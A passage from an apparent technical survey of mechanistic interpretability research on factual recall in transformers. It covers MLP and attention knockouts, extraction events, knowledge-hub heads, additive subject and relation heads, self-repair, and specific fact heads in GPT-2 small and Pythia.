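The rate rose through the layers to nearly 50%, well above the rates at other positions. In the subject's original token embeddings, even the best-scoring token averaged only 19%. The measure counts tokens associated with the subject, whether or not they are accurate. For Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, the top tokens included "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok".

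The researchers then zeroed the MLP outputs at the subject's last token in ten consecutive layers. Doing this in the early layers cut the attributes rate at layer 40 by about 88% on average, while zeroing attention outputs cut it by less than 30%. The early MLP layers are therefore important for building the subject's vector, and they come before the middle layers that Meng and colleagues emphasised. But zeroing ten early MLP layers also gives all the later layers inputs unlike any they received in training, so the rate could fall sharply even if those later layers stored most of the facts.

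In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on a range of newer models. They zeroed five layers at a time and also accepted tokens close in meaning to a candidate. Early MLP layers again mattered most in GPT-2 XL. In Qwen models, zeroing early attention also caused a substantial drop, and they concluded that these models store many of their facts in early attention.

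The evidence does not fully support that conclusion. Early attention also has to combine the pieces of a name at its last token, and without this step the MLP layers would lack the information needed to identify the subject. Choe and colleagues also got a different result when they repeated Meng and colleagues' experiment with frozen outputs. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, freezing the most influential attention layer reduced the benefit of restoring the subject's vector by only 8%, compared with 84% for the most influential MLP layer. They trust the knockout more, because information can bypass a single frozen attention layer.

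### The relation arrives first

The earlier peak for relation tokens suggests that the final token receives the relation before anything specific to the subject. *Relation Before Entity* (Agarwal, 2026) used patching to test this order in four newer models of up to 8 billion parameters.

Suppose the model is processing "The capital of France is". Agarwal replaced the vector at the final token with one from a prompt about the language of France. If the answer changed to "French", the vector controlled the relation. He also used a vector from a prompt about the capital of Japan. If the answer changed to "Tokyo", the vector controlled the specific answer. Patches that changed the relation began to work reliably 10–16 layers before patches that changed the specific answer.

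The most informative test changed both the relation and the country by inserting a vector from a prompt about the language of Japan. Patches in the middle layers mostly produced "French", so they changed the relation but not the country, while patches in late layers mostly produced "Japanese".

Information about the country was available much earlier at its own position. In early and middle layers, swapping the vector at "France" for one from "Japan" changed the answer in 90–100% of cases, while swapping the vector at the final token changed it in about 2%. In late layers this reversed. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes a similar late shift in a model that fills in masked words and can attend in both directions. In that model, the fact stays at the subject through most layers and moves to the masked position around layers 25–28.

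These results support the order of the steps but not the claim that attention heads extract a finished attribute. Agarwal says researchers still need to locate the mechanism that moves information from the subject to the final token.

### Extraction events

To test the third step, Geva and colleagues projected the output of each attention layer at the final token onto the vocabulary. They counted an extraction event whenever the highest-scoring token was the one the model finally predicted:

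$$\arg\max_t\; a^l_{\text{end}} \cdot u_t = \hat{t}$$

Here $a^l_{\text{end}}$ is the summed output of all the heads in layer $l$, $u_t$ is the unembedding column for token $t$, and $\hat{t}$ is the prediction. In GPT-2 XL, 68.2% of prompts had an extraction event in at least one attention layer, with an average of 2.15 layers per prompt. Most of these layers were in the range where blocking attention to the subject harmed the prediction most. The rate for MLP layers was 31.3%. In GPT-J, the rates were 76.7% for attention layers and 41% for MLP layers.

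At an extraction event, the correct attribute ranked first in the attention output, but about 1,000th on average when the researchers projected the subject's vector itself. This means attention was not simply passing on the subject's top-scoring word.

An extraction event is an observation, not a causal test. It doesn't depend on the size of the output, so a layer that adds 0.1 to the logit of " Italy" counts as much as one that adds 5, provided " Italy" is the top token in each layer's output. The answer might also have been the model's top prediction before that layer and, as with direct logit attribution, a later layer might cancel the contribution.

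The researchers made the evidence more causal by blocking attention and counting the events again:

| What the final token can attend to in GPT-2 XL | Prompts with an extraction event |
|---|---|
| Everything | 68.2% |
| Everything except the subject | 30.2% |
| Only the subject | 31.5% |
| Only itself and the subject's last token | 44.4% |
| Only itself | 32.9% |
| Only the subject's last token | 23.5% |
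| Only the first token | 0% |

Extraction depends on which positions the final token can attend to, but extraction events still occurred on almost a third of prompts when it could attend only to itself. In those cases, attention may have repeated an answer that had already reached the final token by another path. An extraction event therefore does not show that the layer extracted the attribute from the subject at that point.

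Another experiment connects extraction to the first step. Geva and colleagues gave later attention layers outdated vectors for the subject, taken from early in the network, and the extraction rate fell by up to 50%. Outdated vectors for the other tokens lowered the rate less. The rate was only 5% with those tokens' raw embeddings, but 59% with their vectors after a single layer. The subject's tokens seem to need much more processing before attention can use them.

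### Knowledge hubs

Geva and colleagues next looked for facts in the weights of individual heads. They calculated each head's full OV table, which scores every pair of input and output tokens:

$$G = E\,W_{OV}\,E^\top$$

Here each row of $E$ is a token's embedding, and $W_{OV}$ acts on the input token's row. In 30.2% of the extraction events in GPT-2 XL, some head had the attribute among its ten highest-scoring outputs for one of the subject's tokens. For example, one head links "ito", the end of the name Barry Zito, to "pitcher". These links came from 150 different heads, mostly in layers 24–45.

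Seven heads extracted the attribute for at least 10% of the prompts, and the researchers called them "knowledge hubs". The strongest pairs in their tables cover hundreds of associations. Here are some from three of the seven, with layers and heads in the paper's own numbering, which starts at one:

| Head | Examples of strong pairs |
|---|---|
| Layer 43, head 25 | Helsinki → Finnish, Blackhawks → Chicago, Texas → Texans |
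| Layer 36, head 20 | Japanese → Tokyo, Haiti → Haitian, Israel → Hebrew |
| Layer 31, head 9 | Sven → Swedish, Yuan → Beijing, stadt → Germany |

A single head thus links a team to its city, a country to its people and a city to a nationality. If each relation is a separate attention unit, the hubs implement several units each, which is one half of the superposition hypothesis. But the right number of units is uncertain, as it was for skip-trigrams. Nearly all of these pairs also fit one broad operation, "write words connected with the same place", and under that description each head might implement only one unit.

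The number of pairs also does not show whether there is attention head superposition, which requires units spread over several heads. A GPT-2 head writes in only 64 dimensions, so hundreds of unrelated pairs would have to interfere, but only within that head. The pairs also overlap heavily. "Hiro", "Tsuk" and "Samurai" all lead to "Japanese" in the same head and could share a direction. Geva and colleagues did not ablate the seven heads, so they did not test whether any fact depends on a combination of them. Their table also uses raw token embeddings, although the heads read vectors that many layers have changed.

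In *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, Elhelo and Geva (2024) used similar tables to search for 20 operations in four categories: knowledge, language, translation and simple algorithms such as finding a word's first letter. For most operations, a head qualified if the right output was among its top ten for at least 15% of the test pairs, a fairly low bar. Of the GPT-2 XL heads that qualified for any operation, 38% did so in more than one category. Such a mix is harder to explain as a single job than a list of places and peoples. The share was only 11% in both the 8B and 70B versions of Llama-3.1. Smaller models may have to share heads more, but the share was the same at both Llama sizes, and both models use grouped-query attention, which could also explain the difference from GPT-2 XL.

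They also found that many heads performed the same operation to different degrees. In Pythia 12B, removing the heads that scored highest for linking countries to capitals reduced accuracy on capitals from 97% to zero. Removing random heads left it at 95%, and performance on other tasks hardly changed. The group therefore matters for capitals, but the researchers removed up to 150 heads per operation, and each might have mapped many countries to their capitals by itself. Superposition would require the mapping to depend on several heads together, with no single head containing it.

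### What selects the attribute

The hubs raise a problem for the third step. When the subject comes before the relation, as in the Colosseum prompt, the subject's vector cannot depend on which fact the prompt requests. The heads of one layer together bring the following from the subject's last token $s$ to the final token:

$$\sum_h A^h_{\text{end},s}(r)\; W^h_{OV}\, x_s$$

The relation $r$ affects only the attention weights, so a head that favours " Italy" over " Rome" when it attends to "Colosseum" does so whether the correct answer is a country or a city.

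Several heads can together select the right attribute. Suppose that when they attend to "Colosseum", Head A adds 3 to the score for " Italy" and 1 to the score for " Rome", and Head B does the reverse. If a prompt about the country gives Head A a weight of 0.8 and Head B a weight of 0.2, " Italy" receives 2.6 and " Rome" 1.4. Swapping the weights reverses the result. Alternatively, attention could move both attributes to the final token, where an MLP layer would select one.

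*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) uses constructions to show that both options can work in principle. In one, each relation has its own head, which attends to the subject only when the prompt is about that relation. Another spreads attention evenly and uses an MLP to do the selecting. A third uses only two heads per layer but more layers, so the number of relations does not determine how many heads a layer needs.

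The extraction rates cannot distinguish between these options. An event requires only that the correct token ranks first in the summed output of 25 heads. " Rome" could be a close second, and no single head needs to rank " Italy" first. Chughtai and colleagues found many heads that extract attributes other than the one needed to complete the prompt.

Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*. They tested four models with 7–8 billion parameters on prompts whose answer depends on the year, such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for". Changing the relation altered how attention to the subject was divided among the heads much more than changing the year did. They then took the 10% of heads whose attention to the subject changed most with the relation, and removed only what these heads carried from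 the subject's last token. This changed the model's top prediction on 52–67% of prompts, compared with 8–12% for random heads with contributions of similar size. The relation therefore seems to guide recall by changing which heads attend to the subject, although a tenth of all heads is still a large group.

Niwa and colleagues also found a second route, in which the final token attends directly to the year. Copying this signal from a run with one year into a run with another recovered 37–49% of the difference in the model's preference between the two answers. When they froze the MLP outputs at the final token, the recovery fell to 1% or less. Attention moved the year to the final token, and the MLP layers there turned it into a preference for the right answer.

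This second route carries the year, not the subject's attributes. But *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025) reports that MLPs play a similar role for subjects in prompts with several correct answers. The paper finds that attention brings information about the subject to the last token, where MLP layers promote all the correct answers. The same mechanism could explain part of recall in GPT-2 XL, where MLP layers produced extraction events on some prompts for which no attention layer did.

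## Factual recall as a sum of many heads

Geva and colleagues proposed that late attention heads extract the requested fact from the subject's vector. Chughtai and colleagues found that few individual heads select the requested fact. Some write facts about the subject whether or not they are relevant to the prompt, while others write words that fit the relation, whatever the subject is. The model predicts " Italy" because both groups of heads raise its score.

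They had hoped instead to find a real example of attention head superposition. Factual recall interested them because a model probably knows many more kinds of facts than it has heads, so it might have to retrieve facts with combinations of heads.

### The prompts and the wrong answers

The researchers wrote 106 prompts by hand for ten relations, such as "plays the sport of", "has the capital city of" and "has the primary macronutrient of". (The subjects they list add up to only 93.) Their main model was Pythia-2.8b, and they kept a prompt only if the correct answer was among the model's ten highest logits. The correct answer usually came first. They avoided prompts with more than one good answer, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and answers the model could copy from the subject's name. This left mostly sports, places and other facts with one-word answers, so the results cover a narrow part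 of what a model can recall.

Each prompt had two lists of wrong answers. One contained words connected with the subject, such as "Rome" for the Colosseum, and the other contained words that fit the relation, such as "Albania".

The second list matters because a common measure of success misses part of the mechanism. In the name-completion task, Wang and colleagues measured the logit of " Mary" minus the logit of " John". A head that raises the logit of every name by the same amount has no effect on this difference, even though the model must determine that the next word is a name before it can complete the sentence. Chughtai and colleagues wanted to see the equivalent step for facts, in which the model determines that the answer is a country.

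### Subject heads, relation heads and mixed heads

They sorted heads by the subject and relation shares of their direct logit attribution to the correct answer. They averaged each share over all prompts with the same relation and took the ratio:

$$\rho_h = \frac{\text{average share from the subject}}{\text{average share from the relation}}$$

A head is a subject head for that relation if its ratio is above 10, a relation head if its ratio is below 1/10, and a mixed head otherwise. Because each average covers only one relation, the same head can be a subject head for countries and a mixed head for sports.

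Subject heads often "misfire". For example, when the prompt is "Michael Jordan is from the country of", at least one subject head still adds a significant amount to the logit of " basketball". Chughtai and colleagues found only a handful of heads, such as L17H2, that adjust their attention depending on which attribute is requested, and all of them had to do with countries.

Relation heads give high scores to a whole category of words. On the prompt about which country the Eiffel Tower is in, the most important relation head gave its highest scores to "territory", "territories", "countries" and "country". "France" came eleventh, behind "England" and "Netherlands". The order hardly changed when the researchers replaced the Eiffel Tower with another landmark.

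Mixed heads contribute to the logit from both the subject tokens and the relation tokens. The category is broad enough to include heads whose two contributions are very unequal. On the Colosseum prompt, for example, the mixed head L26H8 adds 0.963 to the logit of " Italy" from the subject and only 0.109 from the relation.

The MLP layers at the final token behave much like the relation heads, but with even broader categories. When the researchers summed the outputs of all these layers on the Eiffel Tower prompt, the top tokens were "Niger", "Burk" (the start of Burkina Faso) and "Georgia". The correct country had no advantage over the others. In earlier experiments, MLP layers had a different role at the subject's last token, where they help build the vector that subject heads read. Chughtai and colleagues suspect that the layers at the final token build on the output of relation heads or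 use information about the relation directly, but did not determine which.

The researchers also found all three kinds of head in GPT-2 XL, where they looked at sports and countries. In the following figures for Pythia-2.8b, the first column classifies the ten heads that contribute most on each prompt, and the second shows how much of the correct answer's logit comes from each source.

| | Share of the top ten heads | Share of the logit |
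|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | 37% | 18% |
| Relation heads | 33% | 24% |
| Mixed heads | 30% | 27% |
| MLP layers | – | 30% |

Relation heads and MLP layers together supply more than half of the support for the correct answer, but neither distinguishes it much from other answers of the same type. The mix of head types varies by relation. The top ten heads for sports include two subject heads, one relation head and seven mixed heads, while those for countries include four subject heads, two relation heads and four mixed heads. The second column shows how support for the correct answer is divided, and leaves out several components that lower that answer's logit.

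### Adding up the Colosseum prompt

Chughtai and colleagues call a mechanism additive if several components each raise the correct answer's logit directly, their outputs differ in kind, and the correct answer benefits from the overlap between them, even if some components raise another answer's logit more. The requirement that outputs differ excludes identical heads that merely make the model more confident.

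They illustrate this with a model that decides whether a number is divisible by 6. One circuit adds 1 to the score for "yes" if the number is even, another adds 1 if it is divisible by 3, and a constant subtracts 1.5. The score is positive only when the number is divisible by 6, although neither circuit tests for that by itself. For example, 12 scores 0.5, so the output is "yes", while 4 and 9 each score −0.5, so the output is "no".

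On the Colosseum prompt, Pythia-2.8b ranks "Italy" first, "Albania" second and "Rome" third. Albania has little to do with the Colosseum and Rome is not a country, so the runners-up fit the idea that two separate sources of support meet in the right answer. The direct contributions of two mixed heads show how the sum can correct a single head:

| | L26H8 | L23H22 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 1.072 | 1.257 | 2.329 |
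| Italian | 1.071 | 1.179 | 2.250 |
| Rome | 1.206 | 0.938 | 2.144 |

L26H8 alone ranks "Rome" above "Italy". L23H22 ranks "Italy" first, and so does the sum, but in the sum "Italy" leads "Rome" by only 0.185, which makes it about 20% more likely if nothing else distinguishes them. Both heads get most of their contribution from the subject, and the Colosseum is as closely connected with Rome as with Italy.

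The components that read the relation can widen this gap. The following numbers are invented, but they produce the same ranking as the real model:

| | From the subject | From the relation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| Albania | 2 | 7 | 9 |
| Rome | 6.5 | 2 | 8.5 |

Neither column puts "Italy" first, but after the softmax "Italy" still has a probability of about 82% among the three. A lead of two or three points is enough, so giving wrong answers some support along the way does little harm to the model's final prediction.

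Chughtai and colleagues speculate that models use the additive mechanism rather than selecting the country directly because it takes fewer steps. To select the country directly, a model must first work out the relation and then use it to control what a later head reads. A subject head and a relation head can instead run in parallel.

### Why removing a head may change little

The tables add up each component's contribution, but they do not show what would happen without that component. The obvious test is to remove the subject heads and see whether the model still recalls the fact, but this is complicated by self-repair, in which other parts of the network make up for the loss.

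In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla on 1,209 factual prompts. They replaced one layer's output at the final token with its output from other prompts, and compared the drop in the top answer's logit with the layer's direct contribution to that logit. Replacing the output also deprives later layers of information, so they expected the drop to be at least as large as the direct contribution. On most prompts and in most layers, the drop was smaller.

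They found two causes of this compensation. The first was in later attention layers. When they replaced attention layer 18 on one prompt, attention layer 20 contributed more than before. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads. The second cause was in late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the leading answer. Once an attention layer stopped promoting that answer, these MLP layers lowered its logit less. In the middle of the network, where compensation was strongest, the two effects together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

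Wang and colleagues had already seen "backup heads" take over in GPT-2 small. They suspected the cause was dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and could teach it to cope with missing parts. McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in Chinchilla, which was trained without dropout, so dropout is not necessary for it. But because they replaced whole layers, they could not tell which heads took over or whether those heads normally do the same job.

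Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda tested single heads on ordinary text in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*. Their models included GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium. They define self-repair as the difference between the actual change in the correct token's logit and the change in the head's direct effect:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}_h$$

Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the logit, but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2. The self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. The amount of self-repair varied greatly from token to token, even for the same head. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model did better without the head.

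Part of the compensation comes from the final layer normalisation and involves no backup head. If removing a head reduces the scale from $S$ to $S'$ and nothing else changes, the effect on the logit is

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}_h$$

If the logit is 12, the head contributes 0.5 and $S/S'$ is 1.02, removing the head changes the logit by 0.02 × 12 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.27, rather than −0.5. A 2% change in the normalisation scale therefore offsets almost half of the loss.

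Rushing and Nanda attribute about 30% of self-repair to this effect. They measured this figure only on the 2% of tokens where each head had its largest direct effect. They calculated the repair as a share of that direct effect and limited it to between 0 and 100% on each token, because the raw ratios were sometimes extreme. They recommend treating the result as a sign that the effect exists, not as a precise measurement.

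Another part comes from individual MLP neurons. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 in response. If removing the head also stops the neuron's subtraction, the logit falls by only 0.3. The drop is small because the neuron no longer cancels part of the head's output, not because it has replaced that output. A researcher who saw only the small drop might wrongly conclude that another head held the same fact.

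Some repair may still involve heads with the same ability. Rushing and Nanda suggest that several heads can perform a task such as copying a name, and that the first to do so also signals that the task is complete. If a researcher removes that head, the signal disappears and a later head performs the task instead. In GPT-2 medium, they added three times the output of L21H1 to that head's own input. Its contribution fell, which is consistent with their hypothesis. They also note that induction heads do not seem to be repaired in this way, which is evidence against the hypothesis as a general account.

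Self-repair appears after an intervention, but layers can also partly cancel one another's output in normal use. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that each layer tends to undo part of what the previous layer wrote in five of seven model families. In those models, a sum of contributions would include much that the next layer removes. They did not find this pattern in GPT-2 and did not test Pythia.

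### Cutting the direct path

Chughtai and colleagues avoided most of the problem by removing only what a component sends straight to the logits. This is a simple case of path patching, which changes the effect of one component on another along a chosen route and leaves all other routes as they were. For a class of heads $C$, the final vector becomes

$$x'_{\text{end}} = x_{\text{end}} - \sum_{h \in C} h_{\text{end}} + \sum_{h \in C} \tilde{h}_{\text{end}}$$

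where $\tilde{h}_{\text{end}}$ is the replacement output. Every later layer still receives the original output, so no later head or MLP layer can respond to the change. The final normalisation can still react unless the researcher also freezes its scale.

They cut this path for one class of component at a time and measured how much the loss rose. The loss is lower when the model gives the correct answer a higher probability. These are the results for three relations:

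| | Original loss | Without subject heads | Without relation heads | Without mixed heads | Without MLP layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plays the sport of | 0.68 | +17% | +254% | +346% | +483% |
| Is in the country of | 0.51 | +250% | +710% | +375% | +207% |
| Has the primary macronutrient of | 1.60 | +191% | +11% | +69% | +189% |

If the loss is the usual average of negative log probabilities, a loss of 0.51 corresponds to a typical probability of about 60% for the correct country. That probability falls to about 17% without the subject heads' direct contributions and to less than 2% without the relation heads'. The relation heads make the model much more likely to name a country at all, though they do not identify Italy as the right one.

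The paper concludes that losing any of the four mechanisms does significant harm. This holds for the countries, but increases of 11% and 17% are small compared with the others. Relation heads seem to matter little for macronutrients, as do the direct contributions of subject heads for sports.

The method removes terms from the same sum that direct logit attribution describes, so it measures how much the prediction depends on those terms. It does not test whether later heads need information from the removed ones. Because it removes a whole class of heads together, it also cannot show whether two particular heads depend on each other.

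### Moving relation heads between subjects

If relation heads ignore the subject, their outputs should be interchangeable between athletes. Chughtai and colleagues took the outputs of the top five relation heads on a prompt about one athlete and inserted them into a prompt about another. This time later layers could respond to the change. On average, the model did no worse at naming the sport. For countries, the probability of the correct answer did not fall, although the correct answer's lead over the other subject's country shrank slightly.

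The result supports the distinction between subject and relation heads in Pythia-2.8b, but only on average over some of the relations. The swap tended to help when the original answer had a low probability. The researchers suspect that these heads also carry something like the model's confidence, which the patch transfers too.

Pythia-6.9b, a larger model, behaves differently. Its head L26H6 attends only to the relation's tokens, but its output favours "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham. When the researchers stopped the relation's tokens from attending to the athlete's name, L26H6 promoted the same set of sports for every athlete and no longer favoured the correct one. Without this intervention, therefore, information about the athlete reaches the word "sport" before L26H6 reads from it.

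The ratio test classifies L26H6 as a relation head because its contribution comes from the relation's tokens. But the head also helps to choose between sports, which relation heads in the smaller model mostly do not do. The labels are based on where a head reads, and in a larger model it may be harder to infer from this which information the head uses.

### Heads that read another head's answer

A team at Google DeepMind studied the same model on a narrower task with many more subjects. They used 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football. For each of them, Pythia-2.8b gave the correct sport a probability above 50%. Each prompt began with the example "Fact: Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf".

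They patched the direct path from each head and MLP layer to the logits, using activations from a prompt about an athlete who plays a different sport. They measured the difference between the logits of the two sports, so anything that promoted all sports equally cancelled out. A few heads stood out, and L16H20 was the most important. These heads mostly attended to the last token of the athlete's name.

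The researchers then used path patching to find what the heads were reading at the name. They replaced one component's output there, but only along the path through a chosen head's OV circuit to the logits. For the second to sixth most important heads, much of the effect came from L16H20. At the name, L16H20 attends to its own position and writes the sport there, where later heads can read it. At the end of the prompt, it reads the name again and adds directly to the sport's logit.

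L21H9, the second most important head, is therefore not an independent source of evidence. If L16H20 wrote the wrong sport, L21H9 would probably be affected too. Chughtai and colleagues list both heads as subject heads for sports and describe the mechanisms they identify as independent. The two heads' contributions to the logit do add, but contributions can add even when one head depends on the other.

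This may help explain why cutting the subject heads' direct path raised the loss on sports by only 17%. The cut removes L16H20's output at the end of the prompt but leaves its output at the athlete's name. Later heads could still read the sport there and pass it on.

Google DeepMind researchers also tested how much L16H20 could do alone. They combined its OV matrix with the unembedding vectors for the three sports to make a simple linear classifier. When this replaced everything from layer 16 onwards, accuracy fell only from 100% to 98%. However, the researchers had restricted the classifier to those three sports. So L16H20 can identify the sport almost by itself, but something else must make the model name a sport instead of, say, continuing with "his".

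Other heads are important for only some of the athletes. L19H24 was consistently important only for baseball players, while L22H17 was important for basketball players and some baseball players. A large set of facts might be spread across several heads in a similar way, but the team did not investigate what distinguishes the baseball players for whom L22H17 is important from the rest.

In a preliminary experiment in March 2024, Anthropic researchers studied the same question using features. They trained a sparse autoencoder on layer 9 of an 18-layer model. On the Michael Jordan prompt, they looked for the feature at "Jordan" that most favoured "basketball" over "golf". That feature also responded to words such as "layup" and "point guard".

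They next asked which later heads would turn this feature into the right answer. If $d$ is the feature's direction, each head gets the score

$$\text{score}_h = (u_{\text{basketball}} - u_{\text{golf}}) \cdot \text{norm}(W^h_{OV}\,d)$$

Many heads in many layers scored highly, and the top five were in layers 11, 13 and 14. The same heads turned a baseball feature into baseball words and a tennis feature into tennis words.

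Like the OV probes, the score does not measure how much a head attends to "Jordan" on a real prompt. Still, the heads look much more like copies of one another than like parts of a single computation spread across them. Each head maps basketball to basketball, and the description "write the sport stored at this position" fits all three sports.

### Addition, redundancy and superposition

In an appendix, Chughtai and colleagues explain what they had hoped to find. They imagine two heads, X and Y, that retrieve three kinds of fact, A, B and C. When a head attends to the subject, it writes

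$$X = A + 2B - 2C, \qquad Y = A - 2B + 2C$$

If the prompt calls for A, both heads attend to the subject and their outputs sum to 2A. If it calls for B, only X attends, and its output contains twice as much B as A; if it calls for C, only Y attends, and its output contains twice as much C as A. The two heads handle three kinds of fact, much as two heads in the toy model shared three skip-trigrams.

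The scheme works only if the relation controls which heads attend to the subject. If X and Y attended to it on every prompt, the sum would always be 2A, and the model would never retrieve B or C. The misfiring subject heads were therefore evidence against the original idea. The researchers concluded that the model did not use information about the relation in this way often enough to support that idea.

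That conclusion rests on a small set of prompts and mainly on one model. Niwa and colleagues' results suggest that the control heads would need to combine like X and Y is more common in some larger models than in Pythia-2.8b, but they do not show that heads combine this way.

The appendix cites the number of heads that seem to do the same thing as some evidence for superposition. To explain why a model would have several heads that copy names, it suggests treating them as one shared head. The heads that lower the correct name's logit might then belong to that shared head too. But duplicate heads are weak evidence for superposition, because using several similar heads as one takes up space instead of saving it.

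The sports heads fit redundancy well. L16H20 can separate three sports almost perfectly, and the heads in Anthropic's model each seem able to produce the right word from the same feature. Subject and relation heads fit addition better, because they contribute different kinds of information and each contribution makes sense by itself. On the Colosseum prompt, L26H8 boosts "Rome" most because it writes words connected with the subject's place and culture. A researcher can understand this head without the other components, but needs them to explain why the model answers "Italy".

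Many of the heads that together support one answer are also polysemantic, meaning that each has several uses. When Chughtai and colleagues looked at L21H9 on 10,000 other prompts, its leading words included "stock", "beer" and "gun" as well as "tennis". L18H25 seemed to specialise in transport and consumables, but it still ranked among the more important heads for sports and countries, perhaps because words such as "Golf" and "track" belong to both sport and transport. None of these experiments tested for interference between units, or for a unit that becomes clear only when a researcher combines the heads.

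*Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) still includes the additive account in its summary of how models recall facts. It also finds that the range of answers a relation allows predicts how concentrated the relation's features are in individual heads. How widely features are spread across heads may therefore differ between relations even within one model, so a result for sports need not apply to capital cities.

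The search method may also have made addition easier to find. Chughtai and colleagues mainly examined the heads with the largest direct contributions, which are the most likely to make sense alone. In their example, the contributions of X and Y to B and C cancel on prompts for A, so a description of the unit must include the negative terms. If a real unit consisted of many small contributions, some negative, it would be easy to miss in a ranking of the ten strongest heads.

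## Individual fact heads in GPT-2 small

Some heads in GPT-2 small affect the model's answers to factual prompts so strongly that researchers have tried to work out what each one does. They have described L9H8 and L10H0 as helping the model name a country's capital, and L10H7 and L11H10 as helping it give the true answer when the prompt contains a false one. If these descriptions are right, it is reasonable to study at least part of factual recall one head at a time. Later experiments confirmed most of the effects but cast doubt on some of the descriptions.

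### Passing on a country's name

Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, tested GPT-2 small on 225 prompts (15 wordings for each of 15 countries), such as "As we all know, the capital of France is". With the logit lens, they saw the country's name become prominent at the final position in layer 9 and the capital overtake it in layer 10. The model seemed to first retrieve "France" and then turn it into "Paris".

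To find the heads responsible, Lv and colleagues used path patching to replace each head's direct contribution to the final vector with its average over all the prompts, which carries no information about the particular country. The capital's logit fell most when they replaced the contribution of L9H8 or L10H0. Both heads attend mainly to the country's name, and the more they attend to it, the further their output points in that name's unembedding direction (the correlation was 0.77 for L9H8 and 0.90 for L10H0). The researchers concluded that these two heads pass the country's name to the final position.

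The correlations are good evidence that the heads copy the name, but they don't rule out that the heads also do something else. If $s$ is the country's position and the head reads little else that matters, then

$$h_{\text{end}}\cdot u_{\text{France}} \approx A_{\text{end},\,s}\,\big(W_{OV}\,x_s\big)\cdot u_{\text{France}}$$

If a head copies all countries about equally well, its attention will correlate strongly with the left-hand side. But the same formula holds for " Paris", so a head that wrote both words could have a strong correlation for each.

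L9H8 seems to pass on the question and also supply part of the answer. When Lv and colleagues applied its OV circuit to the vector at the country's name, they found correct capitals among the five highest-scoring tokens. The circuit produced some capitals even from the country's raw embedding, before any layer had processed it. L10H0 showed no such ability. The researchers describe it as an amplifier for L9H8, or for whatever answer is already leading.

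The model also uses L10H0 for a wider range of facts than L9H8. When the prompts asked which company had developed a product, L10H0 was still active but L9H8 was not. A description of L9H8 therefore has to mention countries, because "passes on the subject of a fact" would wrongly imply that it also helps with products such as the iPhone.

In these prompts the relation comes before the subject, so the vector at "France" can already reflect that the prompt is about a capital. In the Colosseum prompt the subject comes first, so its vector cannot depend on the relation. Lv and colleagues therefore also tried prompts of the form "France's capital is". The same two heads remained important, but the probability of the country's name at layer 9 fell from about 50% to 5%, and the model favoured "located" instead.

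### From France to Paris

Lv and colleagues next asked what the MLP layers do with the name. They approximated each MLP layer's output at the final position as a weighted sum of the outputs of the heads in the same layer, the incoming residual stream and a constant vector:

$$m \approx b + \sum_h w_h\, h_{\text{end}} + w_r\, x_{\text{end}}$$

A positive weight means that the MLP amplifies what a head has just written, and a negative weight means that it erases some of it. L9H8 had the highest weight in layer 9, and the researchers concluded that the MLP makes this head's output stand out from the others. But the weight was 0.08, so the MLP strengthened the head's output by only 8%, while it erased 64% of what L9H11 had written. If L9H8 stands out after this layer, that is mostly because the MLP weakens other heads.

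The capital's logit overtakes the country's in the MLP of layer 10. The MLP's output is almost at right angles to the unembedding directions of both words, so applying the logit lens to it reveals neither. Lv and colleagues projected the constant $b$ onto the plane that contains these two directions. The projection pointed almost exactly from the country towards the capital, with a cosine similarity of 0.946. A plane has only two dimensions, so for any one country a random vector would align at least this well about one time in ten. They found a similar alignment in GPT-2 large, with a cosine similarity of 0.821.

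They compare this step to applying a function, get_capital, to the country that the heads passed on. However, $b$ is the same vector for every prompt in the set. It can shift the prediction from countries towards capitals, but it cannot by itself select "Paris" for France and "Tokyo" for Japan. That information has to come from somewhere else, possibly from L9H8, which already writes some capitals. On this reading, the MLP resembles the final-position MLP layers that Chughtai and colleagues studied in Pythia, which raised the logits of countries in general without favouring the correct one.

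### A last layer that lowers the answer

The capital's probability then drops sharply in the final layer. Lv and colleagues found two causes. Most heads in layer 11 attend to the first token, and several of them write common words such as "the" and "and", which dilute the answer. The layer's MLP also shifts the prediction towards an average of all tokens, weighted by how often each occurs in text. When the researchers restricted the heads to the final position and subtracted the MLP's constant vector, the capital's probability rose from 5.53% to 25.93%.

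They interpret this as a guard against overconfidence, since confident mistakes incur a high loss in training. The evidence for the MLP's role is weaker in GPT-2 small than in the larger models. In GPT-2 medium, the constant vector pointed from the capital towards the average token with a cosine similarity of 0.976, but in GPT-2 small the similarity was relatively low. They call their explanation of the final MLP anecdotal because they could test it only in GPT-2 models.

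A low probability for "Paris" is also not necessarily a fault, because GPT-2 predicts how a text continues, and "the capital of France is" may well continue with "not" or "a". Lv and colleagues found that the model favoured "not" on these prompts. Adding one or two examples of the form "The capital of Japan is Tokyo" to the prompt made the capital more likely and the final drop smaller.

### A false statement in the prompt

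In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) studied recall when the prompt contradicts the fact. They used prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model can recall "Apple" from training or copy "Google" from the first sentence. On 10,000 such prompts, GPT-2 small gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one in 96% of cases.

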